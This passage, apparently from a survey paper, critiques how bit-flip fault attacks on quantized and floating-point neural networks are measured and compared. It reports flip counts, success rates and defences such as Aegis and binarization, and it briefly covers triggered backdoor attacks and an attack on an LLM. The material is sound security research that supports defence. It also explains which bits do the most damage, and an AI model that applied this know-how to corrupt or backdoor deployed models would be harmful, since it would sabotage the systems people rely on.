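and at least one of these inequalities is strict. If the measures cover everything the attacker cares about, there is no reason to choose a dominated attack.

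Bai and colleagues' results for the 8-bit VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 93.20%, make a useful example:

| Attack | Accuracy after the attack | Success rate | Flips | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample attack | 86.06% | 100% | 7.40 | None |
| T-BFA, stealthy version | 89.83% | 96.7% | 14.53 | None |
| Fault sneaking attack | 88.80% | 96.8% | 253.92 | None |
| Gradient descent attack | 85.51% | 100% | 21.54 | Single sample attack |
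| Retraining the last layer | 84.31% | 98.7% | 11,298.74 | Single sample and gradient descent attacks |

The single sample attack dominates two of the other attacks but not T-BFA or the fault sneaking attack, which both left the network more accurate. T-BFA preserved more accuracy than the fault sneaking attack and used about a seventeenth of the flips, but it does not dominate that attack because it succeeded on 967 of the 1,000 images and the fault sneaking attack succeeded on 968. With one more success, T-BFA would have matched that success rate and dominated the fault sneaking attack.

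On ImageNet, the single sample attack dominates all four rivals against the 8-bit ResNet-18 and three of them against the 8-bit VGG-16. It doesn't dominate the gradient descent attack on VGG-16 because that attack's post-attack accuracy was 73.29%, compared with 73.28% for the single sample attack. This is a difference of five images in 50,000, and the gradient descent attack needed 197 flips to the single sample attack's 70.

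It therefore makes sense to ignore very small differences. If gaps under one percentage point in success rate don't count, only the single sample attack and T-BFA remain undominated on the CIFAR-10 VGG-16. Researchers should choose such margins before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that rules out a rival attack.

Post-attack accuracy also varied widely between attacks, with a standard deviation of 3.17 points for the single sample attack and 3.92 for T-BFA. With 1,000 attacks of each type, the 3.77-point gap between their averages is far too large to be sampling error, but the order could easily be reversed for any one image. If the accuracies were independent and roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen single sample attack would leave the network more accurate than a randomly chosen T-BFA attack about 23% of the time.

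T-BFA's result in the table also needs careful interpretation because Rakin and colleagues designed the attack for whole classes. Losing one class entirely would leave this VGG-16 with about 84% accuracy at best. T-BFA left it at 89.83%, so in Bai and colleagues' tests it probably moved only part of each class. In the T-BFA paper, Rakin and colleagues exclude the source class from post-attack accuracy, since the attack is supposed to misclassify those images. A perfect attack on one class would then score about 93%, compared with 84% under Bai and colleagues' definition. Comparing two attacks using accuracy from different papers could therefore make one appear to dominate the other, or hide that it does, only because the definitions differ.

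Dominance doesn't rule out useless attacks, so a comparison also needs minimum standards. In the triggered attacks on the 8-bit VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues' own method left 92.04% accuracy and succeeded 95.59% of the time with 6.6 flips. It doesn't dominate the retraining attack that left 19.77% accuracy, because the retraining attack had a higher success rate. Similarly, no attack that flips a bit can dominate doing nothing, which takes zero flips.

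It also needs to cover everything the attacker gives up. Bai and colleagues tested six trigger sizes against an 8-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where the images measure 32 by 32 pixels:

| Trigger | Accuracy after the attack | Success rate | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 51.84% | 95.02% | 14.9 |
| 8 × 8 | 75.40% | 95.18% | 9.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 88.82% | 95.67% | 4.3 |
| 12 × 12 | 91.43% | 98.61% | 1.5 |
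| 14 × 14 | 92.00% | 99.82% | 0.4 |
| 16 × 16 | 92.15% | 99.99% | 0.1 |

Every row dominates all the rows above it, so the largest trigger looks best on all three measures. But it covers a quarter of the image, so a person would be much more likely to notice it than the smallest trigger, which covers 3.5%. A fair comparison of triggered attacks should use the same trigger size or treat the size as a fourth measure. Adding measures, such as the number of memory pages that Roy and colleagues report, has the drawback that fewer attacks will dominate one another.

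### Fixing two measures and comparing the third

When neither attack dominates, a researcher can set a required success rate and accuracy, then compare how many flips the attacks that meet both need. This method is easy to understand and suits an attacker with specific requirements.

ProFlip's headline claim takes roughly this form. Chen and colleagues say that it needs 28 to 34 times fewer flips than TBT, the older triggered attack, while reaching the same or a higher success rate. Their results for the two attacks are:

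| Network and dataset | Accuracy, ProFlip and TBT | Success rate, ProFlip and TBT | Flips, ProFlip and TBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.3%, 89.1% | 97.9%, 93.2% | 12, 413 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 88.1%, 86.1% | 94.8%, 93.5% | 16, 557 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 95.3%, 73.9% | 94.5%, 73.8% | 20, 565 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 68.3%, 69.1% | 97.4%, 99.9% | 19, 568 |

ProFlip dominates TBT in the first three rows. On ImageNet, its success rate and accuracy are lower, so the claim of an equal or higher success rate is wrong there. Chen and colleagues raised ProFlip's stopping point from 94% to 97% for this comparison, to bring it closer to TBT. This increased the number of flips from 15 to 19 and the success rate from 94.3% to 97.4%. The results don't show whether ProFlip could reach 99.9%, or how many flips it would need.

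In the SVHN row, by contrast, the flip ratio of 565 to 20 probably understates ProFlip's advantage over TBT, because TBT used more flips and still had a lower success rate, at 73.8%.

This casts little doubt on the conclusion that ProFlip needs far fewer flips than TBT, but the exact factor is less certain. Compared with the 84 flips that Rakin and colleagues reported for TBT on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, ProFlip's 12 are a sevenfold improvement rather than a 34-fold one.

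The required accuracy and success rate can also determine which attack needs the fewest flips. On the CIFAR-10 VGG-16 in the dominance example, suppose an attack may lose at most 5% of the clean accuracy, so post-attack accuracy must be at least 88.54%. Only T-BFA and the fault sneaking attack qualify, and T-BFA needs fewer flips (14.53). If the requirement is instead a success rate of at least 99%, only the single sample and gradient descent attacks qualify, and the single sample attack needs fewer flips (7.40). None of the attacks meets both requirements.

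### Fixing the number of flips

Evaluators can also give every attack the same flip budget. Wang and colleagues use 50 flips to test Aegis, their defence against targeted and triggered attacks. Aegis attaches small extra classifiers to a network's hidden layers and randomly varies which of them can produce the final prediction, so many inputs leave the network without passing through the altered weights.

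Wang and colleagues chose a budget of 50 flips because earlier Rowhammer work had treated 24 as the limit, and they estimate that 50 would take several hours. But at DeepHammer's rate of about five seconds per flip, 50 flips would take roughly four minutes once the attacker has found suitable memory cells. Whether a budget is generous may therefore depend on the machine.

On a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, Aegis kept ProFlip's success rate to 20.3% with 50 flips but only to 58.3% with 500. Aegis did better than the other defences at both budgets, and ProFlip reached a 100% success rate against those defences with far fewer than 500 flips. However, a reader who saw only the 50-flip result would overestimate how well Aegis protects the network.

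Small changes in the flip budget matter most near a sudden drop in accuracy. *SilentStriker* (2025), an attack on language models, greatly reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems once it reached 20 flips. Going from 20 to 60 made little further difference, but a budget just below 20 would make the attack look weak. *TFL* (2026), a later attack, allows at most 50 flips and compares its results with SilentStriker's at exactly 50. That comparison may count flips that SilentStriker hardly needs.

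A flip budget works better as a maximum than as a fixed number, because more flips can weaken an attack. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) describes an attack on a small image network that became less effective after 35 flips. The search chose each bit for its effect when flipped alone, and some of these effects conflicted when the bits were flipped together.

A very large number of flips can make a defence hard to judge. *SANAI* (2026) proposes an error-correcting code stored in the weights and tests it with 500 flips chosen by progressive bit search. On an ImageNet ResNet-18, the code corrected every error in the weights it covered, but accuracy was still only 1.5%. The code covered 10% of the model, and flips in the other 90% lowered the accuracy. The accuracy figure alone could suggest that the code failed to correct errors, rather than that it covered too little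 of the model.

Even when the flip count is fixed, researchers sometimes report only one of the other two measures. Wang and colleagues report only the success rate for most of their results. They also tried restricting ProFlip to the first three hidden layers, where Aegis has fewer chances for an input to exit early. Against Aegis, this version had a higher success rate than their unrestricted adaptive version of ProFlip in six of eight combinations of network and dataset. But it lowered accuracy on clean images by 6.2 to 27.8 points, whereas the original ProFlip lowered it by about 2. A table of success rates alone would make the restricted attack look stronger, although its larger accuracy loss would make it much easier to detect.

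### Curves and combined scores

Curves avoid the need to choose a single budget or required level. Galil and colleagues report the relative loss of accuracy after different numbers of sign-bit flips in a binarized ResNet-18, a network whose weights can take only two values:

| Flips | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost, as a share of clean accuracy | 0.14% | 12.90% | 60.71% | 90.35% | 96.50% |

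This network would seem almost immune if it were tested with only one flip, but five flips ruin it. Galil and colleagues conclude that binarization alone gives negligible protection. That is fair for attackers who can make five flips, but binarization may offer some protection against those limited to one or two.

Curves are less convenient for targeted attacks, since a two-dimensional plot can show only two of the three measures. The third has to stay fixed or vary without being shown. Each point also requires a new set of attacks, which takes a lot of compute when one set involves 1,000 separate searches. And if two curves cross, the reader still has to decide which part of the plot matters.

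A combined score always produces a ranking. A simple version adds accuracy and success rate, in percentage points, and subtracts a penalty c for each flip:

$$S = A' + \text{ASR} - c\,N_{\text{flip}}$$

On the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, T-BFA scores 186.53 and the single sample attack 186.06 when flips carry no penalty. The single sample attack scores higher once the penalty c exceeds 0.066 percentage points per flip. There is no obvious reason to choose a penalty just above that value over one just below it, so the score hides the disagreement between the measures without resolving it.

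A high penalty can give absurd results. With c = 1, the gradient descent attack on the ImageNet VGG-16 scores about −24, even though it succeeded every time and barely reduced accuracy, while doing nothing scores about 73. Bai and colleagues chose the weights in their optimization problem to make the search work, not to express how much a point of accuracy matters, so those weights don't settle the trade-off either.

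For targeted attacks, it is probably best to state the required accuracy and success rate in advance, then compare the number of flips among the attacks that meet both. Reports should still give all three measures for every attack, including those that don't qualify, so that readers with other requirements can make their own comparison.

### Added flips as a measure of defence

A paper about a defence often reports how many more flips an attack needs once the defence is in place. This number can be misleading when the other measures change too. Bai and colleagues tested four attacks on an 8-bit ResNet-18 with ImageNet, with and without piece-wise clustering:

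| Attack | Flips without the defence | Flips with it | Added flips | Ratio | Success rate without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-BFA | 24.57 | 273.56 | 249 | 11.1 | 79.3%, 90.1% |
| Fault sneaking attack | 441.21 | 729.94 | 289 | 1.7 | 99.7%, 99.5% |
| Gradient descent attack | 18.54 | 107.59 | 89 | 5.8 | 100%, 100% |
| Single sample attack | 7.37 | 51.11 | 44 | 6.9 | 100%, 100% |

The defence made T-BFA use 11 times as many flips, but T-BFA also succeeded more often. The retrained network may separate the classes less clearly, which would let a long enough search change the predicted class of more images. The defence probably hinders an attacker who can make only 25 flips, but it may help one who can make 300.

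The defence also lowered the network's clean accuracy from 69.50% to 63.62%, a loss of 5.88 points whether or not anyone attacks. T-BFA lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, with or without the defence. An operator who cares mainly about overall accuracy would lose more from this defence than from the attack, though overall accuracy does not measure the harm from making the network misclassify a particular image.

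Added flips and ratios also rank the attacks differently. The single sample attack had the fewest added flips, which Bai and colleagues treat as an advantage. But it started from only 7.37 flips, and its count grew by a larger factor than the counts for the gradient descent and fault sneaking attacks. Ratios seem more useful for comparing attacks that start from very different counts. For an attacker who can make only a fixed number of flips, the count with the defence in place matters more than either measure.

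Even the average of 51.11 flips may depend on the settings. Bai and colleagues started this search with a limit of 50 flips, compared with 5 for the undefended network, and never tried a lower one. The average is so close to 50 that most of the attacks probably used all 50. Some might have succeeded with fewer, in which case the sevenfold increase overstates the protection the defence provides.

A defence can also work without increasing the number of flips an attack uses. On CIFAR-10, piece-wise clustering reduced the retraining attack's triggered success rate from 84.25% to 39.78%, while the attack's flip count fell from 18.9 to 14.2. A reader who looked only at flip count would conclude that the defence had helped the attacker.

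Bai and colleagues also tested networks with twice the width. This raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet to 71.35%, but increased the number of flips the single sample attack needed only from 7.37 to 8.48. They judged piece-wise clustering the better defence because it added more flips. That is right if only the number of flips matters, but an operator may prefer the wider network, which gains almost two points of accuracy, to piece-wise clustering, which loses nearly six. However, the wider network is also larger and slower, and one extra flip adds little protection.

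Chen and colleagues tested a defence that hides the parameters ProFlip would otherwise attack. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 97.9% to 73.7% and the flip count rose from 12 to 111. Both changes favour the defender, so the defence clearly worked against this attack. The search stopped after altering 30 weights, short of its 94% target, so the 111 flips don't show how many the attacker would need to reach that target.

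### Defences that help one kind of attacker

A defence that makes it harder to ruin a network may make it easier to misdirect. Wang and colleagues tested two defences designed for untargeted attacks. BIN stores part of the network's weights as −1 or +1, and RA-BNN also restricts the signals passed between layers to those two values. The results below count how often each defence raised or lowered the attack success rate at 50 flips, across two network architectures and four datasets:

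| Attack | BIN: higher, equal, lower | RA-BNN: higher, equal, lower |
|---|---|---|
| TBT | 5, 0, 3 | 3, 0, 5 |
| Early version of the single sample attack | 4, 4, 0 | 4, 4, 0 |
| ProFlip | 4, 0, 4 | 2, 0, 6 |

Neither defence reduced the success rate of the single sample attack. In four of the eight cases, the attack already succeeded every time without a defence, so the rate couldn't rise. In the other four, all on VGG-16, the rate rose by a large amount, for example from 57.6% to 100% on CIFAR-10 with either defence. The results for the triggered attacks are mixed, and RA-BNN lowered their success rates more often than it raised them. Wang and colleagues' statement that these defences might make networks more vulnerable to targeted attacks is therefore well supported for the single sample attack, but too broad for triggered attacks on RA-BNN.

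The fixed budget may account for part of the effect. Wang and colleagues report that TBT needed 206 flips on an ordinary network but only 50 on the binarized version to reach a similar success rate. A limit of 50 therefore stops TBT early on the ordinary network but not on the binarized one. With a limit of 206, the two success rates would be about equal, and the difference would appear in the flip counts.

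These defences also lower clean accuracy. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) reports losses of about 4.1% for BIN, 2.9% for RA-BNN and 1.2% for Aegis. These figures match the averages across Wang and colleagues' eight test cases, but the losses varied widely between cases. BIN lowered accuracy by 1.26 points on one CIFAR-10 network and by 11.16 on a network trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Yan and colleagues also object that each existing defence protects against only one kind of attack.

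Aegis helped against an untargeted attack, although Wang and colleagues didn't design it for that. With Aegis, the attack needed 2 to 38 times as many flips to reduce accuracy to chance, depending on the network and dataset. Because that range is so wide, an average would be a poor guide to how well Aegis would protect any particular network.

How much a defence helps also depends on whether the attacker knows about it. With 50 flips on a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, the early single sample attack succeeded 6.3% of the time against Aegis. When Wang and colleagues changed the attack to target Aegis's extra classifiers as well, the rate rose to 60.8%. With the same network, dataset and number of flips, a simpler defence that had extra classifiers but no random choice between them did better than Aegis against the original attack, at 3.5%, but worse against the adapted one, at 99.1%.

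## Comparing attacks across bit-widths and number formats

A short calculation suggests that, with the usual way of quantizing weights, a network with 4-bit weights may be about as hard to attack as the same network with 8-bit weights, even though it takes up half as much memory and each weight can take only 16 values instead of 256.

### How far one flip can move a weight

Let w_max be the largest absolute weight in a layer and N the bit-width. The step size is w_max divided by 2^(N−1) − 1, and flipping the top bit changes the stored integer by 2^(N−1) units. The real weight therefore moves by

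$$|\delta w| = 2^{N-1}\,\Delta = \frac{2^{N-1}}{2^{N-1}-1}\;w_{\max}$$

Flipping the top bit changes a weight by 128/127 of the largest weight at 8 bits, 32/31 at 6 bits and 8/7 at 4 bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes each quantization step about 18 times as large, but the top bit is worth only a sixteenth as many steps, so the change grows by just 13%.

Flipping the next bits down also moves a weight by similar amounts at both widths. For the second bit from the top, the change is 0.50 of w_max at 8 bits and 0.57 at 4 bits. An 8-bit weight also has four lower bits that a 4-bit weight lacks, but flipping the largest of these moves the weight by only 0.06 of w_max, so they are of little use to an attacker.

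The calculation matters because attacks flip the top bit far more often than any other. *ZeBRA* (2021), which proposes an untargeted attack that needs no data, notes that the Bit-Flip Attack tends to flip top bits and so turns small weights into large ones. Across thousands of runs of three attack methods, *DeepNcode* found that the top bit changed in 80.4% of altered 8-bit weights and 71.4% of altered 4-bit weights. If an attack changed one random bit per weight, the shares would be 12.5% and 25%.

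The result assumes that w_max stays the same and that the whole layer shares one step size. Retraining at a lower bit-width can change w_max. Abumandour and colleagues describe formats that give each channel or small block of weights its own step size. This usually makes the jump smaller, because w_max is then the largest weight in a smaller group. The formula gives only the size of the jump, and the damage depends on the rest of the network.

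### Results at 8, 6 and 4 bits

The 2019 tests of the Bit-Flip Attack fit this calculation. Rakin and colleagues attacked four CIFAR-10 networks at three bit-widths, with five runs each, and counted the flips needed to bring accuracy below 11%. The medians were as follows, with the lowest and highest counts in brackets:

| Network | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 (7–17) | 11 (8–13) | 7 (7–12) |
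| ResNet-32 | 12 (8–31) | 12 (9–23) | 14 (10–17) |
| ResNet-44 | 11 (6–22) | 15 (13–17) | 15 (14–50) |
| ResNet-56 | 18 (16–22) | 17 (16–21) | 21 (9–24) |

From 8 to 4 bits, the median number of flips fell for ResNet-20 and rose for the other three networks. Rakin and colleagues saw no obvious relation with bit-width, which is a fair reading, but five runs are too few to rule out a difference of several flips.

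*DeepNcode* repeated the attack 100 times in each setting. Its results for successful runs show a more complicated pattern:

| Network and dataset | Average, 8 bits | Average, 4 bits | Lowest, 8 bits | Lowest, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 19.00 | 14.87 | 8 | 4 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 105.73 | 79.83 | 49 | 36 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 104.47 | 171.05 | 17 | 11 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 428.05 | 498.83 | 60 | 47 |

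On CIFAR-10, the attack needed fewer flips on average at 4 bits than at 8, while on CIFAR-100 it needed more. The higher CIFAR-100 averages come partly from very long runs. The longest on ResNet-18 took 614 flips at 4 bits and 360 at 8 bits. The lowest count was smaller at 4 bits in all four cases. Since each lowest count is an upper bound on the minimum number of flips needed, these counts suggest that the 4-bit networks were, if anything, slightly more fragile.

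*DeepNcode* also tested the N-to-1 and ordinary 1-to-1 versions of T-BFA and the early version of the single sample attack. Counting the Bit-Flip Attack, 15 combinations of attack, network and dataset have results at both bit-widths. The average was lower at 4 bits in 11 of them. The 4-bit average ranged from less than half to about twice the 8-bit average. Bit-width can therefore matter for a particular attack and network, even though its overall effect is modest.

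These 15 comparisons exclude the stealthy version of T-BFA because many of its runs stalled, which makes its flip counts misleading. Against VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, its average rose from 5.60 flips at 8 bits to 12.37 at 4 bits, but its success rate also rose, from 5.83% to 46.86%.

### Attacks that count weights and attacks that count bits

The effect of bit-width also depends on which quantity the attack is designed to minimize. Bai and colleagues tested four targeted attacks at 8 and 4 bits. The flip counts below are for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The last column gives the range of the ratio across all four networks they attacked, two on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet.

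| Attack | What the search limits or selects | Flips, 8 bits | Flips, 4 bits | 8-bit count divided by 4-bit count, four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample attack | Bits | 7.37 | 7.96 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| T-BFA, stealthy version | Bits | 24.57 | 24.79 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Gradient descent attack | Weights | 18.54 | 11.45 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Fault sneaking attack | Weights | 441.21 | 157.53 | 2.3 to 3.4 |

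These comparisons are unusually well controlled because, for each attack and network, the success rates at the two bit-widths differ by little more than one percentage point and the accuracy losses by less than one.

The two attacks that work on individual bits needed about the same number of flips at both bit-widths. The other two needed far fewer at 4 bits, probably because Bai and colleagues had them keep down the number of altered weights rather than altered bits. If a weight's new value is unrelated to its old one, about half its bits change, so altering the same number of weights takes about half as many flips at 4 bits as at 8. The fault sneaking attack's count fell even further, perhaps because rounding to 4 bits erases some of its smaller changes.

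Changing the bit-width can reverse which attack needs fewer flips. On the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, the gradient descent attack needed more flips than T-BFA at 8 bits (21.54 versus 14.53) but fewer at 4 bits (10.31 versus 11.23). Comparisons of flip counts should therefore state the bit-width.

Triggered attacks show an even sharper contrast. Bai and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet are:

| Attack | Bit-width | Flips | Success rate | Accuracy lost |
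|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 8 | 605.4 | 94.99% | 3.51 points |
| TBT | 4 | 268.2 | 95.42% | 3.42 points |
| Triggered samples attack | 8 | 3.4 | 95.63% | 0.05 points |
| Triggered samples attack | 4 | 11.2 | 99.98% | 1.89 points |

TBT's flip count fell by more than half, while its post-attack accuracy and attack success rate barely changed. This fits the same explanation, since TBT fixes in advance how many weights to alter. But the explanation doesn't cover the ImageNet VGG-16, where TBT's flip count fell only from 4,631 to 4,359 and its success rate fell too.

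The triggered samples attack used more than three times as many flips at 4 bits, but it also succeeded more often and reduced accuracy more, so the two flip counts are for different success rates. Bai and colleagues limited the attack to 50 flips on this network and did not search for the fewest flips that would reach a given success rate. The 4-bit attack might have reached a 95.63% success rate with far fewer than 11.2 flips.

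The ResNet-20 results on CIFAR-10 are a better test of this attack because the success rates (96.06% at 8 bits and 96.48% at 4 bits) and accuracy losses (4.07 and 4.21 points) nearly match. The attack needed 4.5 flips at 8 bits and 4.6 at 4 bits.

### Clean accuracy and retraining

Changing the bit-width usually changes a network's clean accuracy as well as its storage format. In Bai and colleagues' tests, ResNet-18 on ImageNet had a clean accuracy of 69.50% at 8 bits and 66.77% at 4 bits. An attack that leaves the network at 66% has therefore lowered its accuracy by 3.50 percentage points at 8 bits but only 0.77 points at 4 bits.

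Retraining can recover much of the accuracy, but it changes the weights. Rakin and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 networks at each bit-width, so their 8-bit and 4-bit versions of ResNet-20 differ in their weights as well as their bit-width. The difference of three flips between the medians could come from the weights rather than the bit-width. Retraining also didn't always preserve accuracy, as ResNet-44 reached 93.60% at 8 bits but only 91.52% at 4 bits.

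*DeepNcode* avoided this problem by quantizing trained networks directly. But direct quantization to 4 bits rounds the weights much more coarsely and may leave a network closer to failure before the attack begins. Neither method isolates the effect of bit-width, so the most convincing comparison would use both and report clean accuracy for each. If the results agree, the quantization method probably isn't responsible for them.

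### Flips as a share of stored bits

Papers often express the number of flips as a share of all the bits in the network. For a network with W weights, this share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{N_{\text{flip}}}{N\,W}$$

The Bit-Flip Attack flips 13 of the 93.5 million bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, or 0.000014%. If 13 flips also ruined a 4-bit version, the share would be 0.000028%. The 4-bit network would then look twice as resistant, even though the attacker flipped the same number of bits.

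The many zeros in these percentages also make mistakes easy to miss. Rakin and colleagues' attack on ResNet-50 flipped 11 of 204 million bits, or about 0.000005%, but they report roughly 0.00003%, which is more than five times too high.

Reporting flips as a share of all bits makes sense for random memory errors. If each bit in a network of N weights, stored at W bits each, has the same small probability ρ of flipping, the expected number of errors is ρNW, so halving the bit-width halves it. When an attacker chooses which bits to flip, the number of flips is a better measure, because extra bits that the attack leaves alone don't by themselves add work.

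### Floating-point networks

Floating-point weights don't have the limit on jump size that quantization provides. The standard 32-bit format stores a weight as

$$w = (-1)^{s}\,(1+f)\,2^{\,e-127}$$

where s is the sign bit, f is a fraction stored in 23 bits, and e is an integer stored in eight exponent bits. For any weight between −2 and 2, which covers most weights in a typical network, the top exponent bit is 0. Flipping it adds 128 to e and so multiplies the weight by 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A weight of 0.05 becomes 1.7 × 10^37. If the weight's absolute value is 1 or more, the result is infinite or not a valid number.

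Most of the other bits are much less dangerous. For weights of ordinary size, the next exponent bit is 1, and flipping it shrinks the weight to almost zero. A flip in the fraction changes the weight by at most half of its value. So a random flip has roughly a 1 in 32 chance of hitting a catastrophic bit.

Flipping the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight can make the weight enormous, so in 2019 Rakin and colleagues could break a floating-point ResNet-18 by flipping that bit in a single random weight, without gradients, data or a search. A one-flip result on a floating-point network is therefore weak evidence that an attack is good at finding bits, and it shouldn't be ranked alongside flip counts for quantized networks. For a triggered or targeted attack, the harder task is to keep accuracy high, because an enormous weight tends to ruin the network's output on every input.

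Formats with fewer exponent bits limit how much one flip can enlarge a weight. FP16 has five exponent bits, and flipping the top one multiplies a small weight by 65,536. bfloat16 has eight, like float32, so the same flip multiplies the weight by 2^128. A reader therefore can't tell from "16-bit" alone how much damage one flip can do.

### Binary networks

At the other extreme, a binary network stores each weight in a single bit. The step-size formula doesn't apply, because its denominator is zero when N = 1. Each weight in a layer is either +s or −s for some fixed size s, so a flip reverses the weight's sign but can't turn a small weight into a large one, which is the change the Bit-Flip Attack relies on most at higher bit-widths.

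Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *RA-BNN*, measured the effect on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10. They compared an 8-bit network with one that had binary weights and one that also had binary activations, which are the signals passed between layers:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the attack | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 92.7% | 10.0% | 28 |
| Binary weights | 89.01% | 10.99% | 89 |
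| Binary weights and activations | 82.33% | 10.0% | 1,080 |

Binary weights raised the number of flips by a factor of 3.2. This may be an underestimate, since the attack on the binary weights stopped at 10.99% accuracy and the last percentage point can take many flips. As a share of stored bits, the increase would be a factor of about 25, because the binary weights take an eighth of the memory.

Binary activations raised the count by a further factor of 12, probably because a layer with binary outputs can't pass an unusually large value on to the next one. This gain is unrelated to how the weights are stored, so a comparison that describes both networks simply as "binary" would leave out the main source of the protection.

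Fully binarizing the network lowers clean accuracy by more than ten percentage points, so Rakin and colleagues add channels to the layers during training. On ImageNet, this raised clean accuracy from 51.9% to 60.9%, and 5,000 flips reduced it to 37.1%, compared with 4.3% for the ordinary binary network. The wider network stayed far above chance but lost 39% of its clean accuracy, so their claim that it completely defends against the attack is too strong. Some of the improvement also comes from the added channels rather than the number format.

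Other results vary widely. According to the *RA-BNN* paper, He and colleagues (2020) found that the Bit-Flip Attack needed 4 to 28 times as many flips against binary weights. Rakin and colleagues found that the stealthy version of T-BFA needed about five times as many and still succeeded more than 97% of the time. They conclude that binary weights protect less well against targeted attacks than against untargeted ones. The evidence is mixed, because a factor of five is near the bottom of He and colleagues' range but above the 3.2 measured on ResNet-20.

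The number of flips needed also depends on the search method. The attack by Galil and colleagues removed about 90% of a binarized ResNet-18's clean accuracy with five flips. This doesn't contradict the count of 89 flips on ResNet-20, because the networks and search methods differ, but it suggests that some of the protection reported for binary weights may be specific to progressive bit search.

Binary storage can also hinder an attacker by making the network smaller. The triggered attack of Tol and colleagues flips at most one bit per memory page, so it can make far fewer flips in a binary network, which occupies fewer pages. In the binary network they tested, 65 flips were not enough to plant a working trigger. They consider binary networks an effective defence against their attack, but note that faults without the same physical limits might still work.

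### Parameters that stay at high precision

The step-size calculation also helps explain why Abumandour and colleagues found that a typical 32-bit bias group was 65 to 12,000 times as sensitive to a random flip as a typical 8-bit weight group.

The step size for 8-bit weights is set so that the largest weight in the layer just fills the available range. A 32-bit bias instead uses the step size of the 32-bit sum to which the layer adds it, so the largest bias need not fill its range. Flipping bit k changes a bias by 2^k steps, whatever its value. If the largest bias in a layer needs only 16 bits, including its sign, flipping the bit worth 2^30 steps moves a bias by at least 32,768 times the size of the largest one. The layer then clips its output, which limits the error, but the whole channel can remain stuck at its limit for every input.

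Abumandour and colleagues measured how far the error from a single random bit flip spreads through a network, using the share of internal signals that changed by more than 10%. In ResNet18, flips in high-precision parameters changed a median of 54% of signals by that much, and the median accuracy loss was 75 points. For flips in quantized weights, the medians were 1% of signals and no accuracy loss.

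Flip counts are hard to compare between attacks that target different number formats. On four networks, the Bit-Flip Attack needed 6 to 19 flips to reach chance accuracy, while the median successful run of Abumandour and colleagues' attack needed 2 to 4, assuming that every chosen flip succeeds. But their attack flips random bits in the high-precision parameters, whereas Rakin and colleagues designed the Bit-Flip Attack for quantized weights. The lower count is mostly due to where the bits are flipped, so it is weak evidence of how well either method finds damaging bits.

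A random-flip baseline helps separate these effects, but it also depends on the mix of formats. When Abumandour and colleagues spread up to 64 flips over the stored parameters, median accuracy barely changed in five of the six image and speech networks. The exception was DS-CNN, which stores 9.7% of its bits in 32-bit parameters. On average, about six of 64 random flips would land there, compared with 0.1 in the network with the smallest share of high-precision bits (about 0.2%).

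Lowering the bit-width of the weights increases the share of bits held by parameters that stay at 32 bits. If DS-CNN's weights shrank from 8 bits to 4, its 32-bit parameters would hold about 18% of the bits instead of 9.7%, and random flips would hit them nearly twice as often. Researchers should therefore remeasure the random-flip baseline at each bit-width, and ideally run a second baseline with random flips only in the type of parameter that the attack targets.

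Abumandour and colleagues also tested their attack on networks with narrower weights:

| Network | Weights and activations | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 6 bits | 80.0% | 98.1% |
| ResNet8 | 4 bits | 78.9% | 98.7% |
| ResNet18 | 6 bits | 82.4% | 97.1% |
| ResNet18 | 4 bits | 81.7% | 94.6% |

The attack worked at both 4 and 6 bits, but it does not change the weights, so this result is not evidence that 4-bit weights are as vulnerable as 6-bit ones. The 4-bit and 6-bit ResNet18 networks are also poor matches for the 8-bit version, which had a clean accuracy of 95.9%. A paper should state the format of the parameters that the attack changes, as well as the network's nominal bit-width.

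### Flips in compiled code

Some attacks with very low flip counts change a network's compiled code and leave its weights alone. A compiler can turn a network into a program that runs directly on a processor, with the network's structure written into the instructions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, flipped bits in those instructions and needed 1.4 flips on average to reduce accuracy to about chance. They ran the attack five times on each of nine compiled networks.

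Quantization made little difference. The averages on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Floating-point version | Quantized version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The largest gap, for DenseNet121, comes from a single run on the quantized version that took four flips, while the other four runs took one each. Chen and colleagues contrast these results with earlier weight attacks, in which quantized networks needed 2 to 23 times as many flips as floating-point ones. Quantization limits how far a flip can move a weight, but it doesn't limit the effect of flipping a bit in an instruction. One such flip can make the program read a layer's input from the wrong place in memory or skip part of the calculation.

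The average of 1.4 also differs from the flip count of a weight attack because it reflects how well the attacker can predict damaging bits more than how many flips the network can withstand. Chen and colleagues looked for bits that would each ruin the network on their own, so the minimum was one flip in every case. The attacker didn't know the victim's weights and had to predict which bits would work. About 70% of the predictions were right, so the expected number of attempts was 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

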